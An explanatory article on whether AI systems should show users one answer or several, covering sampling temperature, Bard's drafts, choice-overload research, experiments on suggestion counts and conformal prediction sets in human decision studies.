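# Showing users several AI answers instead of one

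## What it means to show several AI answers

A chatbot or other AI system usually gives one answer to a request. It could instead show three or ten and let the user pick one, combine several or reject them all. The answers shown together for one request form an option set. Software already shows option sets to people who write code, identify plants or draft letters. Whether the extra answers help these people depends on where the answers come from and what people do with them.

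### Why one prompt gives many answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would continue the text so far. The software turns these scores into probabilities, draws a token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. One complete output is called a sample. Because each token affects the scores of those that follow, two runs of the same prompt can diverge at the third word and recommend different restaurants.

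A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it works out the probabilities, so that a token with score s gets the probability

p(s) = exp(s/T) / (sum of exp(s′/T) over the scores s′ of all tokens).

If only three words can come next, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top word's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. If the software makes this draw five times, the chance that it picks the top word every time is 49% at a temperature of 0.5, 13% at 1 and 3% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top word's probability approaches 100%, and at zero the software always picks it. The same prompt then gives the same text, apart from rare differences caused by the computer's arithmetic.

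Temperature only reshapes probabilities the model already has. A higher setting makes the model pick less likely words more often, so the answers become more varied and, past a point, worse. It may do little for a model with mode collapse, the tendency to give nearly the same output every time it is asked. The spread of the samples also doesn't measure how likely any of them is to be true. A model that has learned a wrong date will give that date nine times out of ten, and nothing in the samples will show that it is wrong.

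### From ranked links to one answer

Before chatbots, most people who looked something up on the web saw a set of options. A search engine returned a ranked page of links with a short extract from each, and the reader chose among them. This takes work, since the fact a reader wants may be three clicks away and two pages may need reconciling. But Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, point out that a page of links also lets readers see whether separate sources agree and use the publisher's name to help judge how far to trust each one. A chatbot's single answer combines the sources, and any links it gives are less prominent.

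The first experiment randomly assigned 90 people to use either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in prose. They were given five pairs of sport utility vehicles and asked which vehicle in each pair had more cargo space for its length. People with the AI tool took about half as long, 1.6 minutes a task against 3.4. The groups were about equally accurate on the first four pairs, with 95% correct for the AI tool and 92% for the search engine. The fifth pair included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up when the task called for seats down. On that pair, 93% of the search-engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group.

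For option sets, the most important detail is how people phrased their questions. The tool ran at temperature zero, so the same wording always gave the same answer, but different wordings gave different answers. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 sent a single query on the last task. Twenty-three of them got the wrong figure and chose the wrong car, and most of these had pasted in the question as it stood. The other seven, who tended to put the question in their own words, got the right figure and chose correctly. So the model could produce the right answer, but the people who saw the wrong one had no hint that it existed. Afterwards, the group with the AI tool rated it as reliable as the other group rated theirs.

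This was a small study of online workers in spring 2023, and its error rates can't be used to estimate those of current systems. People's tendency to ask only once seems less likely to have gone away, because an answer that looks complete is enough to cause it.

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) describes two searches that show how a second answer can help and how it can mislead. Glassman searched for the daily dose of folate in pregnancy, and Google displayed extracts from two sources whose doses differed tenfold. The gap led her to open both pages, where she learned that the higher dose applied only to pregnancies at raised risk of neural tube defects, a distinction she had not known to ask about. In the other search, she wanted to know how the odds of twins change with the mother's age. Google's AI answer and a second box further down gave identical percentages,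 which looked like confirmation. But both had taken the percentages from the same web page and misrepresented them, because the page's figures covered only women who had used assisted reproduction.

### The forms an option set takes

Option sets differ in how the software produces the candidates, and the table gives one deployed example of each kind.

| Form | How the set comes about | Deployed example |
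|---|---|---|
| Several samples from one model | The software runs one prompt repeatedly | GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant (preview, June 2021), with a pane of alternative suggestions |
| Answers from several models | One prompt goes to different models | Chatbot Arena (spring 2023), a public site that sets two unnamed models' answers side by side for a vote |
| Ranked list | The model scores a stock of candidates and the interface shows the top few | Pl@ntNet (2013), an app that lists likely species for a photograph of a plant |
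| Prediction set | A statistical rule makes the list long enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate | *The Washington Post*'s election-night model (November 2020), which gave ranges for the votes still to come |
| Parallel drafts | The model writes several full versions of one text as starting points | Google's chatbot Bard (March 2023) |
| Alternative plans from an agent | Software that carries out tasks itself proposes or tries several courses of action | OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which since June 2025 can attempt one task several ways at once |

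The forms overlap. Bard's drafts were also samples from one model, and what Codex offers is closer to finished attempts than to plans. Some products add a step after generating the candidates. Perplexity's Model Council, for example, puts a question to several models and has another model combine the replies. The newspaper's ranges are prediction sets for a number, and lists of answers built to the same standard are still rare in consumer products. Researchers call a ranked list a top-k list when it has the same number of entries, k, for every case.

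What readers can learn from differences between AI answers depends on how the answers were produced. If two samples from one model disagree, the model's probabilities were spread over more than one answer. If two models disagree on a question with a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may still have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. A long prediction set indicates that the model is uncertain, but a top-five list has five entries however certain the model is. Two drafts of a letter may differ without contradicting each other.

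### What became of Google's drafts

Google ran the most prominent trial of showing several answers in a general chatbot. It opened Bard to people in the United States and Britain in March 2023 (*Try Bard and share your feedback*). A button marked "view other drafts" revealed three responses to the same prompt, according to 9to5Google's *Google's next Bard update brings 'more variety' to drafts* (2023). Google meant users to pick the best starting point, but Website Planet, a technology site, judged that the drafts rarely contained anything new. Google apparently saw the same weakness, since it promised drafts that are "more distinct from each other" in its *Release Notes* for 21 April 2023.

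On 27 September 2023, Google added a similar-looking feature to Bard that occasionally showed two drafts side by side and asked the user which was better. Google's stated aim was to improve Bard's responses, so the user's own benefit from the comparison was secondary to collecting their judgment.

Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024 and kept the drafts. 9to5Google still listed them among the app's features that March, when Google introduced editing of selected passages. In its tips for the renamed app, Gizmodo described a "Show Drafts" button that revealed the other answers, and found that they might not differ much from the one already shown. In September 2025 a support page from another company, Pawa IT's *Brainstorm for new ideas*, still included instructions to click "Show drafts" for some prompts. Google's help page *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, in a copy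 from April 2026, doesn't mention drafts. It covers how to regenerate the latest response and move between versions with arrows. It is unclear whether Google withdrew the drafts for everyone, or when.

Regenerating an answer differs from showing several at once because the user has to want a second answer first. In the car experiment, nobody who received a wrong answer looked for another, so probably none of them would have used a regenerate button. Putting extra drafts behind a button has some of the same problem, though users can at least see from the button that other answers exist.

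Some AI systems now compare several answers without showing them all to the user. The Gemini 3 version of Google's Deep Think mode, which the company released on 4 December 2025 to subscribers of its most expensive plan, explores several hypotheses at once, compares them, and gives the user a single response without revealing the alternatives.

### Five terms for what can go wrong

Overreliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, as when a driver follows a navigation app onto a closed road. Underreliance means rejecting the answer when it is right, as when the same driver, now distrustful of the app, ignores a correct warning about a traffic jam. Designers have to watch for both, since whatever makes people doubt wrong answers can also make them doubt right ones.

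Anchoring is the pull of the first or most prominent suggestion on a person's later judgment. A house buyer who has seen an asking price of 400,000 may think 380,000 is a bargain even if the house is worth less. Choice overload is when having more options leads people to make worse decisions, feel less satisfied or become less willing to choose at all. For example, someone may scroll through a film catalogue for half an hour and watch nothing. Homogenization is when many people's outputs or choices become more alike, as when thirty job applicants ask the same chatbot for a cover letter. A single applicant can't see this effect, unlike the other four.

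### What the evidence has to settle

The case for showing several answers starts with anchoring. If the first answer biases readers towards it, a second and third might reduce that bias. But an interface has to put one answer first, and Gemini showed one draft and hid the rest. The case therefore depends on evidence about whether people compare the answers or read only the first.

Another claim is that disagreement among the answers warns people of an error. The folate search supports this and the search about twins counts against it, but both are anecdotes. Spatharioti and colleagues have firmer evidence that people act on a visible sign of doubt. In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, they coloured red any measurement to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. On the task where the model tended to err, 26% of people chose correctly without the colouring,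 53% with red marks alone, and 58% with red for doubtful figures and green for confident ones. The gain came mostly from people who saw the marks and sent another query. People shown the marks also checked a little more often when the first answer was right, which took them extra time and left their accuracy on the easy tasks about the same. But a red mark is much easier to notice than a contradiction buried in two paragraphs, and a model that repeats its mistake in every sample gives no signal at all. Whether several answers warn people of an error therefore depends on how often the answers differ when the first one is wrong, and on whether readers notice.

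Advocates also say that showing several options leaves the choice with the user. This argument is strongest when there is no correct answer. Glassman and colleagues observe that a writer's next sentence has no right version, and that only the writer knows what he or she wants to say. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, list possible uses for many responses, such as picking the best, assembling a new text from pieces of several, gathering ideas, and checking a model for bias. But the options may offer only a false choice. If three drafts differ only in their adjectives, the software has settled the substance before the user sees them. Studies therefore need to measure how much the options differ in content, and whether people end up with something they could not have got from the first answer.

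Comparing several answers takes effort. Gero and colleagues interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on language models, and all of them read outputs by hand, from two or three at a time up to a thousand. Many pasted them into spreadsheets. In the user studies that followed, people hesitated to look at too many responses at once, but often became willing when the interface highlighted how the texts were similar and different. This suggests that the effort depends partly on layout. Some effort remains even with a better layout, and people who compare outputs for work will accept it more readily than someone with a quick question, such as how long to boil an egg.

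The last worry is that several answers will confuse people, especially those who cannot judge the options. The car buyers could have looked up a 4Runner's cargo space, but a patient shown three possible diagnoses may have no way to choose between them. We need evidence to tell whether such a person does better with three than with one.

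## Deciding whether to show more than one answer, and how many

Whether a patient does better with three possible diagnoses than with one depends on two rates. Coverage is how often the right answer is somewhere in the option set. Selection accuracy is how often people pick the right answer when it is there. If people choose only from the list, then

accuracy with the list = coverage × selection accuracy.

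Someone who simply accepts a single AI answer is right as often as the AI is. In a radiology study, the AI's single answer was right 75% of the time, and a list of five contained the right answer 80% of the time. With those figures, the list improves accuracy only if people pick the right answer in more than 75/80, or about 94%, of the cases where the list contains it. If they do so in 90% of those cases, they are right 72% of the time overall, which is worse than the 75% they would get by accepting the single answer.

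Users must choose very accurately for a list to beat a single answer, because the list adds few right answers. Suppose the single answer is also the first entry on the list, and that in 100 cases the first entry is right in 75, a lower entry is right in 5, and the list lacks the right answer in 20. Someone who always takes the first entry gets 75 right. Someone who reads further can gain at most 5 cases and could lose any of the 75. If they wrongly abandon the first entry just 4 times, they have to find the right answer in all 5 cases where it is lower on the list to finish one ahead.

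| Single answer is right | List contains the right answer | Selection accuracy at which they tie |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 94% |
| 75% | 90% | 83% |
| 50% | 80% | 63% |
| 95% | 98% | 97% |

A list is most useful when the first answer is often wrong and the right one is ranked just below it. When the model's first answer is right 95% of the time, choosing from even a very good list can improve people's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, and they could lose much more by passing over correct first answers.

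People can also reject everything on the list, or overrule a single answer. To allow for this, add a term for the cases where the right answer is missing:

accuracy with the list = coverage × selection accuracy + (1 − coverage) × rescue rate,

where the rescue rate is how often people find the right answer by themselves when the list lacks it. The single answer needs the same treatment. Suppose people keep a right answer 95% of the time and correct a wrong one 10% of the time. Their accuracy with the single answer is then about 74%. If they also rescue 10% of the cases that the list misses, the list needs a selection accuracy of about 90% to match it. These rates are invented, but they show why an expert and a novice may need different interfaces. A novice rarely rescues anything, so for a novice the simple formula is nearly exact.

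Extra answers also take time to read. Suppose five answers take two minutes longer to read than one, and they increase accuracy from 75% to 77%. Over 100 questions, people would read for an extra 200 minutes and get two more answers right, which is 100 minutes for each. That may be worthwhile for a diagnosis, but it isn't for finding out when a cinema opens.

### What a second option does depends on the question

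The calculation above applies to questions with one right answer. For these, the value of a second answer as a backup is the chance that the first is wrong and the second is right, which cannot exceed the first answer's error rate. Conflicting answers may also prompt people to check, but how often they do is a separate question.

On matters of taste, such as the wording of a wedding toast, the best option is whichever one the person likes most. Suppose a person's scores for drafts are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A single draft then averages 0.5, the better of two 0.67, the best of three 0.75 and the best of six 0.86. The second draft adds 0.17, the third 0.08 and the fourth 0.05, so if the effort of reading each draft is equivalent to losing 0.06 on the same scale, three is the best number. The gain disappears if the drafts are nearly the same, which was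 the complaint about Bard's. Selection accuracy matters much less here because nobody can pick a wrong answer, which makes taste the easiest case for showing several options.

Contested questions include whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, on which informed people disagree largely because they weigh the same facts differently. A single answer either takes a side or blends several positions in proportions that the reader can't see. A second option can present an opposing position in full. Neither formula applies here, because the reader need not pick either option. The number of options should follow the number of positions with serious support, although readers may react differently to two conflicting passages than to three. The risk is treating a settled question as contested. If an established finding and a fringe objection appear side by side at the same length, readers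 may reasonably infer that the evidence is evenly divided.

Many requests mix these kinds. Someone who asks which laptop to buy wants correct battery figures and a laptop that suits him, so it makes sense to suggest several laptops and give one set of figures for each.

### Choice overload

The usual argument against long lists comes from *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), in which the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who came to the table received a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The table with 24 jams drew more shoppers, but 30% of the people who saw 6 jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

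In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from a selection of either 6 or 30. Those with 30 options found choosing both more enjoyable and more frustrating, but rated the chocolate they picked 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.3 among those with 6 options. When the experimenters then offered payment in chocolates or money, 48% of the people who had chosen from 6 took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30.

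Ten years later, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 comparisons from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 people in all. They converted every result to Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread among individuals, with positive values meaning overload. The average was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12. If half of all people would choose something from a small set, a d of 0.02 means 49% would choose something from a large one. The jam study's d was 0.77, which would lower the share from half to about 15%. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in a German supermarket, with 504 people against the original's 249, and his d was 0.02.

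An average of zero could mean that overload never happens, or that it happens in some conditions and reverses in others, so that the effects largely cancel. The separate results support the second explanation. In one experiment by the marketing researcher Alexander Chernev, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. The larger set produced clear overload among people with no ideal chocolate in mind (d = 0.72), but was better for people who had one (d = −0.36). Two of his other experiments showed the same pattern.

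Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, built their own meta-analysis around such conditions. They found a significant overall effect once they took the conditions into account. Four things bring overload on:

- the options are hard to rank, because none is clearly better than the rest
- the decision itself is difficult, for example because time is short
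- people are unsure what they want
- people want to get the choice over with as little effort as possible

The two meta-analyses are mostly compatible because they measured different things. Scheibehenne and colleagues averaged over whatever experiments researchers had chosen to run, while Chernev and colleagues estimated what happens under particular conditions. Scheibehenne and colleagues also found that people with expertise or firm preferences did better with more options. They attributed 68% of the variation in results to real differences between the studies, though much of this came from a few studies with large effects in both directions. They found somewhat more overload in published work than in unpublished work, so looking only at published studies would overstate the effect.

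Researchers still disagree about how well anyone can predict overload. The factors that Scheibehenne and colleagues could code explained 56% of the variation, and they identified no set of conditions sufficient to produce overload. A designer can reasonably treat the four conditions as warning signs, but they don't show how many options are too many.

Neither result applies directly to AI answers. In the 2010 meta-analysis, the small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34, and none of the comparisons began with a single option. Most of the experiments measured satisfaction or whether people chose anything, and few had a correct choice. So they don't show whether a chatbot should give three answers instead of one. But a person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject, wants to be done quickly, and gets three fluent answers that are hard to rank meets all four of Chernev's conditions.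 Three long texts may also take more effort to compare than 24 jars. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment closer to this range, which found that showing two items worked best for turning motivated online browsers into buyers, though that may not be the number that serves buyers best.

Simulating users with language models is cheap, but it may not show designers how many answers would overload real people. In *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing simulated shoppers accepted recommendations at a flat or even rising rate as the conditions for overload became severe. They added a step that makes the simulated shopper hesitate, basing the strength of the hesitation on Chernev and colleagues' analysis of 99 experimental observations. Their shoppers then accepted less often. The simulation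 is more realistic, but it provides no new evidence about people because the researchers built the effect in.

### Experiments that varied the number of suggestions

The closest evidence on showing small numbers of answers comes from a study of writing. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 156 people each wrote four short emails, such as a birthday greeting or a request for a job reference. A pop-up list suggested phrases of up to four words that might come next. It showed zero, one, three or six phrases, a different number for each email. The phrases came from GPT-2, an early language model, further trained on real business emails.

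| | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write an email | 196 s | 188 s | 209 s | 247 s |
| Share of lists from which people took a phrase | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Time to find and pick a phrase | – | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | 5.5 s |
| Share of accepted phrases that people then edited | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Words per email that came from suggestions | – | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Share of people who found the number "just right" | – | 34% | 62% | 44% |

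People took phrases more often from longer lists and edited them less, which suggests that the phrases fitted better. But six suggestions made people significantly slower than one or none. The small differences in speed between none, one and three could have been chance. With three suggestions, the most suggested words ended up in the email, and the largest share of people were happy with the number of suggestions. The emails were about the same length in every condition, so almost half the words came from the software with three suggestions, compared with about a third with one.

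The extra suggestions increased acceptance more among non-native English speakers than among native speakers, but non-native speakers also took longer to choose from six (5.9 seconds against 4.8). Compared with no suggestion, a single suggestion made non-native speakers about 19 seconds faster per email and native speakers about 8 seconds slower, although neither difference was statistically reliable. Even one suggestion may interrupt someone who already knows how to phrase the email.

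People used the suggestions lower on the list less. With six suggestions, they picked the first one 5.8% of the time it appeared and the last one 1.6% of the time. The fourth, fifth and sixth together accounted for 30% of all picks. Buschek and colleagues listed the phrases in the order the model ranked them, so people may have neglected the lower ones because of their position or because they were worse. The researchers also didn't try to choose phrases that differed from each other, and six distinct phrases might have been more worth the extra reading time.

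The study measured speed, use and opinion, but nobody graded the emails, so it can't show whether people who took longer with six suggestions wrote better ones. Four-word phrases are also very quick to read, but a modern chatbot's options may run to several paragraphs each, and a person can't read six of those in five and a half seconds.

People's preferences are a poor guide to whether suggestions save them time. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, had people copy text on a phone keyboard that showed word suggestions always, never, or only when their estimated probability passed a threshold. The more readily the suggestions appeared, the fewer keys people pressed and the better they liked it. But they also typed more slowly on average, because looking at a suggestion and deciding about it took more time than they saved by pressing fewer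 keys. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) describes the suggestion list as one more thing to look at for typists who already divide their attention between the keyboard and the text. If a company asks its users whether they want more suggestions, they may well say yes even where the suggestions slow them down.

### A mathematical model of set size

In *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026) treat the number of options to show as a trade-off between the effort of describing what you want and the effort of looking through the options. A person who wants headphones can describe them in detail and look through a few, or describe them vaguely and look through many. The question is which mix gives the best result for the least effort.

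In their model, every product and the person's ideal product are points on a sphere with d dimensions, one for each feature that matters. A product's value is how closely its direction matches the ideal, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated product. The interaction has three steps.

1. The person sends a message that points roughly towards the ideal. A more precise message costs more effort, in proportion to how far it narrows down what the assistant believes the person wants.
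2. The assistant draws n products at random from its updated beliefs, each independently of the others.
3. The person looks through the n products and picks the best one. This costs effort in proportion to the logarithm of n.

The aim is to choose the precision of the message and the number n so as to maximise

value of the best product − a × log n − b × (information in the message),

where a is how costly it is to look through options and b is how costly it is to describe what you want.

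The best approach depends on how hard it is to look at products (a) and to describe what one wants (b). When both matter, it is usually best to give a partial description and look at several products. As describing becomes harder, the best set grows, and beyond a certain point people should skip the description and just browse, as they do when window shopping. As looking becomes harder, the best set shrinks and people should describe more. A single answer is best when describing is easy enough, because options can't be added in fractions. A second product adds a × log 2 of effort, and may not be worth that much after a precise description. Dong and colleagues give the example of a long research report, which takes so much effort to evaluate that a second one isn't worth having, so the person should put the effort into the request.

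They also consider an assistant that leans further towards the person's message when choosing options, rather than simply drawing from its beliefs. With this assistant and many features, the best policy no longer mixes describing and looking. The person should describe the ideal product precisely and see one option if looking takes more effort than describing, and otherwise say nothing and see many. Mixing the two was therefore partly a way to make up for the simpler assistant's crude choice of options.

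Several of the model's assumptions are questionable. It assumes that people always spot the best product, which removes the main reason to keep a list short when there is a right answer. It also assumes that nobody is overloaded by the options or favours the first one because it is first. It treats the products as independent draws, whereas a language model's answers often resemble each other. The model comes with simulations but no data from people.

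If effort grows with the logarithm of the number of options, going from one option to two takes as much extra effort as going from ten to twenty. The email experiment offers a rough check. People took 2.4 seconds to pick from one phrase and 4.0 from three. From those times, logarithmic growth predicts 5.1 seconds for six phrases, and straight-line growth predicts 6.5. People took 5.5, so the logarithm fits short phrases fairly well. It is unlikely to fit full answers, because people have to read a paragraph before they can reject it. Dong and colleagues note that if effort grew in proportion to the number of options, large sets would be worthwhile only if looking at options took extremely little effort.

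For this reason the model's numbers are of little use to a designer. In the paper's example with 15 features, the best set has 15 products, but the printed formula, with its rounded exponent, gives about 9. The useful result is the trade-off between having users describe what they want and having them look at more options. When an assistant doesn't know what someone wants, it can show five restaurants, or it can ask whether the person eats meat and show two. Before adding a fourth option, a designer should consider whether asking the user one question would help more.

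### A procedure for picking a number

There is too little evidence to recommend one number of answers for every product, but a designer can still choose a sensible number in a few steps with modest testing.

1. **Sort the requests.** Separate those with a right answer, matters of taste and contested questions. For contested questions, count the positions with serious support and show one option for each, within reason. The remaining steps apply to the other two kinds.
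2. **Measure coverage before building anything.** For questions with a right answer, collect a few hundred with known answers and record how often the right one is among the model's first one, two, three and five. Divide the single-answer rate by each of the others to get the selection accuracy that people would need. If it is above 90%, show one answer unless there is good reason to think that users are that discerning.
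3. **Check that the extra options differ.** If the third draft is a paraphrase of the first, it adds reading time and nothing else.
4. **Watch real users choose.** Record which option they pick, how long they take and, where there is a right answer, whether they find it. Include a group that sees only one answer, and don't rely on what users say they prefer.
5. **Put a price on the time.** Work out how many minutes of reading each additional right answer costs, or whether people end up with a draft that they like better. Stop at the last option that is worth its reading time.

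Without any data, one answer is a reasonable starting point for quick facts and long reports. Three is reasonable for short pieces of text where the choice is a matter of taste, since three did best in the email study and the gains from further drafts shrink quickly. Six suits people who need ideas and have enough time.

Showing a fixed number of answers is always a compromise, because the model's uncertainty varies from case to case. In the radiology example, a list of five was longer than necessary in most cases but too short in a fifth of all cases. A prediction set partly avoids this problem by varying the length of the list with the model's uncertainty.

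## Letting the model's uncertainty set the length of the list

A simple way to decide how many answers to show is to add them, most likely first, until their probabilities sum to 90%. This works only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, are often overconfident. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by testing the model on cases with known answers and making the lists long enough to include the right answer in about 90% of those cases.

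### Building a prediction set

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a designer has an app that names birds from photographs and wants the list to include the right species 90% of the time.

1. Collect photographs with known species that played no part in training the model. Say there are 19. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right species. If the model gave "robin" 97% for a robin, the score is 0.03. If it gave "robin" only 20%, the score is 0.80.
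3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. This is the threshold. Say it is 0.85.
4. For each new photograph, list every species that would score 0.85 or less, which means every species with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives "wren" 94% for a new photograph, the list contains only the wren. If it gives three kinds of warbler 40%, 35% and 17%, the list contains all three. If no species reaches 15%, the list is empty and the app needs a fallback, such as a search through all species.

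The 18th score is the right cutoff because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. It takes one of the first 18 places 18/20, or 90%, of the time, and whenever it does, the right species is on the list. Even a poor model reaches 90%, but with longer lists.

### What the 90% does and doesn't promise

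The 90% is an average over many new photographs and many possible sets of calibration cases. Any one set of 19 can be unrepresentative. By the same argument about ranks, roughly one such set in twelve gives a threshold that covers the right species less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is usually within two percentage points of the target.

The 90% guarantee is an average over many cases, so it doesn't apply to any one list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that no method can guarantee 90% for each individual case without assumptions about the data, and that applied papers sometimes describe the guarantee as if it applied to each one. The guarantee also no longer holds when new cases don't resemble the calibration cases, for instance if the designer calibrated the bird app on summer photographs and people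 use it in winter.

The average also does not hold for every subgroup. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) built prediction sets for 1,081 plant species, using photographs from the Pl@ntNet app. The lists were meant to contain the right name 90% of the time, and they averaged only 1.57 species. But for 421 species, the list contained the right name less than half the time. These failures barely affect the overall rate because rare plants make up so few of the photographs. Many species had fewer than ten test photographs, so the count of 421 is rough, but the pattern is bad for an app that botanists might use to find endangered plants.

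One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each species, but this made the average list 780 species long because the method has to put every species with fewer than nine calibration photographs on every list. For those species, the position required in step 3 is beyond the end of the sorted scores. As a compromise, Ding and colleagues divide each probability by how common the species is before applying one threshold to all. The lists then averaged 2.57 species, and the number of poorly covered species fell to 180.

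### A randomised trial against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether lists of varying length help people more than lists of fixed length. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an everyday object photographed from an awkward angle and shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a politician or a sports team. Within each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers matched the error rate of the prediction sets to that of the top-three lists, so both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often. People could always choose an answer not on the list.

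| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first answer is right | 83% | 67% | 91% |
| Top three contain the right answer | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Prediction set contains the right answer | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Average length of prediction set | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Top three against no help (d) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction set against no help (d) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction set against top three (d) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

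The last three rows give the gain in people's accuracy as Cohen's d. All of the gains were statistically significant except the one from showing the top three on the objects task. On the emotions task, people with prediction sets were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% for people with the top three. Speed changed less. People with prediction sets were clearly faster than both other groups on the names task (d = 0.9 against each), but the differences on the other two tasks could have been due to chance.

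Since both lists had nearly the same coverage, the gain must have come from how easily people found the right answer. When the model is confident, a prediction set often contains a single answer, whereas a top-three list always adds two wrong ones. Cresswell and colleagues found that people did best on single-answer sets and also gained most over the other groups there. A follow-up on the emotions task supports this explanation. The researchers loosened the method so that the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 answers, and accuracy fell from 59% to 57%. People did about equally well on sets of the same length under both settings, but the looser method produced fewer single-answer sets. People may also have used the length of a set to judge which cases were hard, and the trial can't separate this effect from the benefit of shorter lists. Both the follow-up and the analysis by set length came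 after the planned tests, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

Much of the benefit of prediction sets therefore came from cases in which they showed one answer. The trial had no group that always saw one answer, so it can't show whether prediction sets beat that simpler design. They might not, because on emotions and names the model's first answer was right more often than people were with any kind of help. On emotions, the prediction set contained the right answer 92% of the time, but people picked it in at most 64% of those cases. They would have had to pick it in 73% of them to match the model's first answer.

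The wording of the display may have encouraged too much trust. The screen for the emotions task read "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of", followed by the prediction set. This presents an average over all cases as if it were the probability for the case on the screen, a mistake Hullman and colleagues warn about. People chose from the set 92% of the time on that task, and on the other tasks the rate was within about a percentage point of the stated coverage.

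### Prediction sets against a single answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did include a group that saw one answer. The researchers asked 600 people to each label 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the images were normal, and the rest had been degraded with heavy blur, snow or frost. Each group saw either no AI answers, the model's top answer, its top ten, or a prediction set meant to contain the correct label 95% of the time. Only the top answer and the top ten came with the model's probabilities. Everyone could search the full set of labels.

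| Share of images labelled correctly | No AI | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Degraded, easy for the model | – | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Degraded, hard, sets averaging 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Degraded, hard, sets averaging 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Overall, the three kinds of help were about equally good. Prediction sets did worse than the single answer on easy images, where the single answer was always right and a longer list could only distract people from it. They did better on hard degraded images, because the lists grew long enough to contain the right label about 90% of the time, while the top ten contained it for only 60% of the images in the third row and 20% of those in the fourth. But people with prediction sets averaging 91 labels did no better than people with no help.

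On hard images that the researchers had not degraded, people shown prediction sets were right 74% of the time when the sets averaged 8 labels and 53% of the time when the sets averaged about 52 labels. The images with longer sets were probably also harder to label, so length explains only part of this drop.

The overall row depends on the mix of images, which the researchers chose to balance easy and hard cases and to include many degraded ones. A product whose users mostly submit clear photographs would see results closer to those for easy images. The method's guarantee also doesn't hold for degraded images, because they don't resemble the calibration cases. Coverage stayed high here partly by luck, since Zhang and colleagues found that it was typically around 80% on other selections of degraded images.

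### Should people be able to answer outside the list?

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) found that people were more accurate under a strict rule, which made them choose from the prediction set, than under a lenient rule, which also let them pick "Other" and give a different answer. This held at every useful setting of the error rate. The 2,751 participants sorted noisy images into 16 categories, such as chair, clock or bottle. People were right 76% of the time without help, and the model's first answer was right 85% of the time.

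The strict rule can lead to better results even though it gives people fewer options, because it stops them from leaving a list that contains the right answer. If coverage is 95%, only 5 lists in 100 lack the right answer. Suppose people would get 2 of those cases right by answering outside the list. Letting them do so then improves accuracy only if it makes them miss fewer than 2 of the other 95 that they would otherwise have gotten right. People who can't tell whether the list contains the right answer will probably miss more than that.

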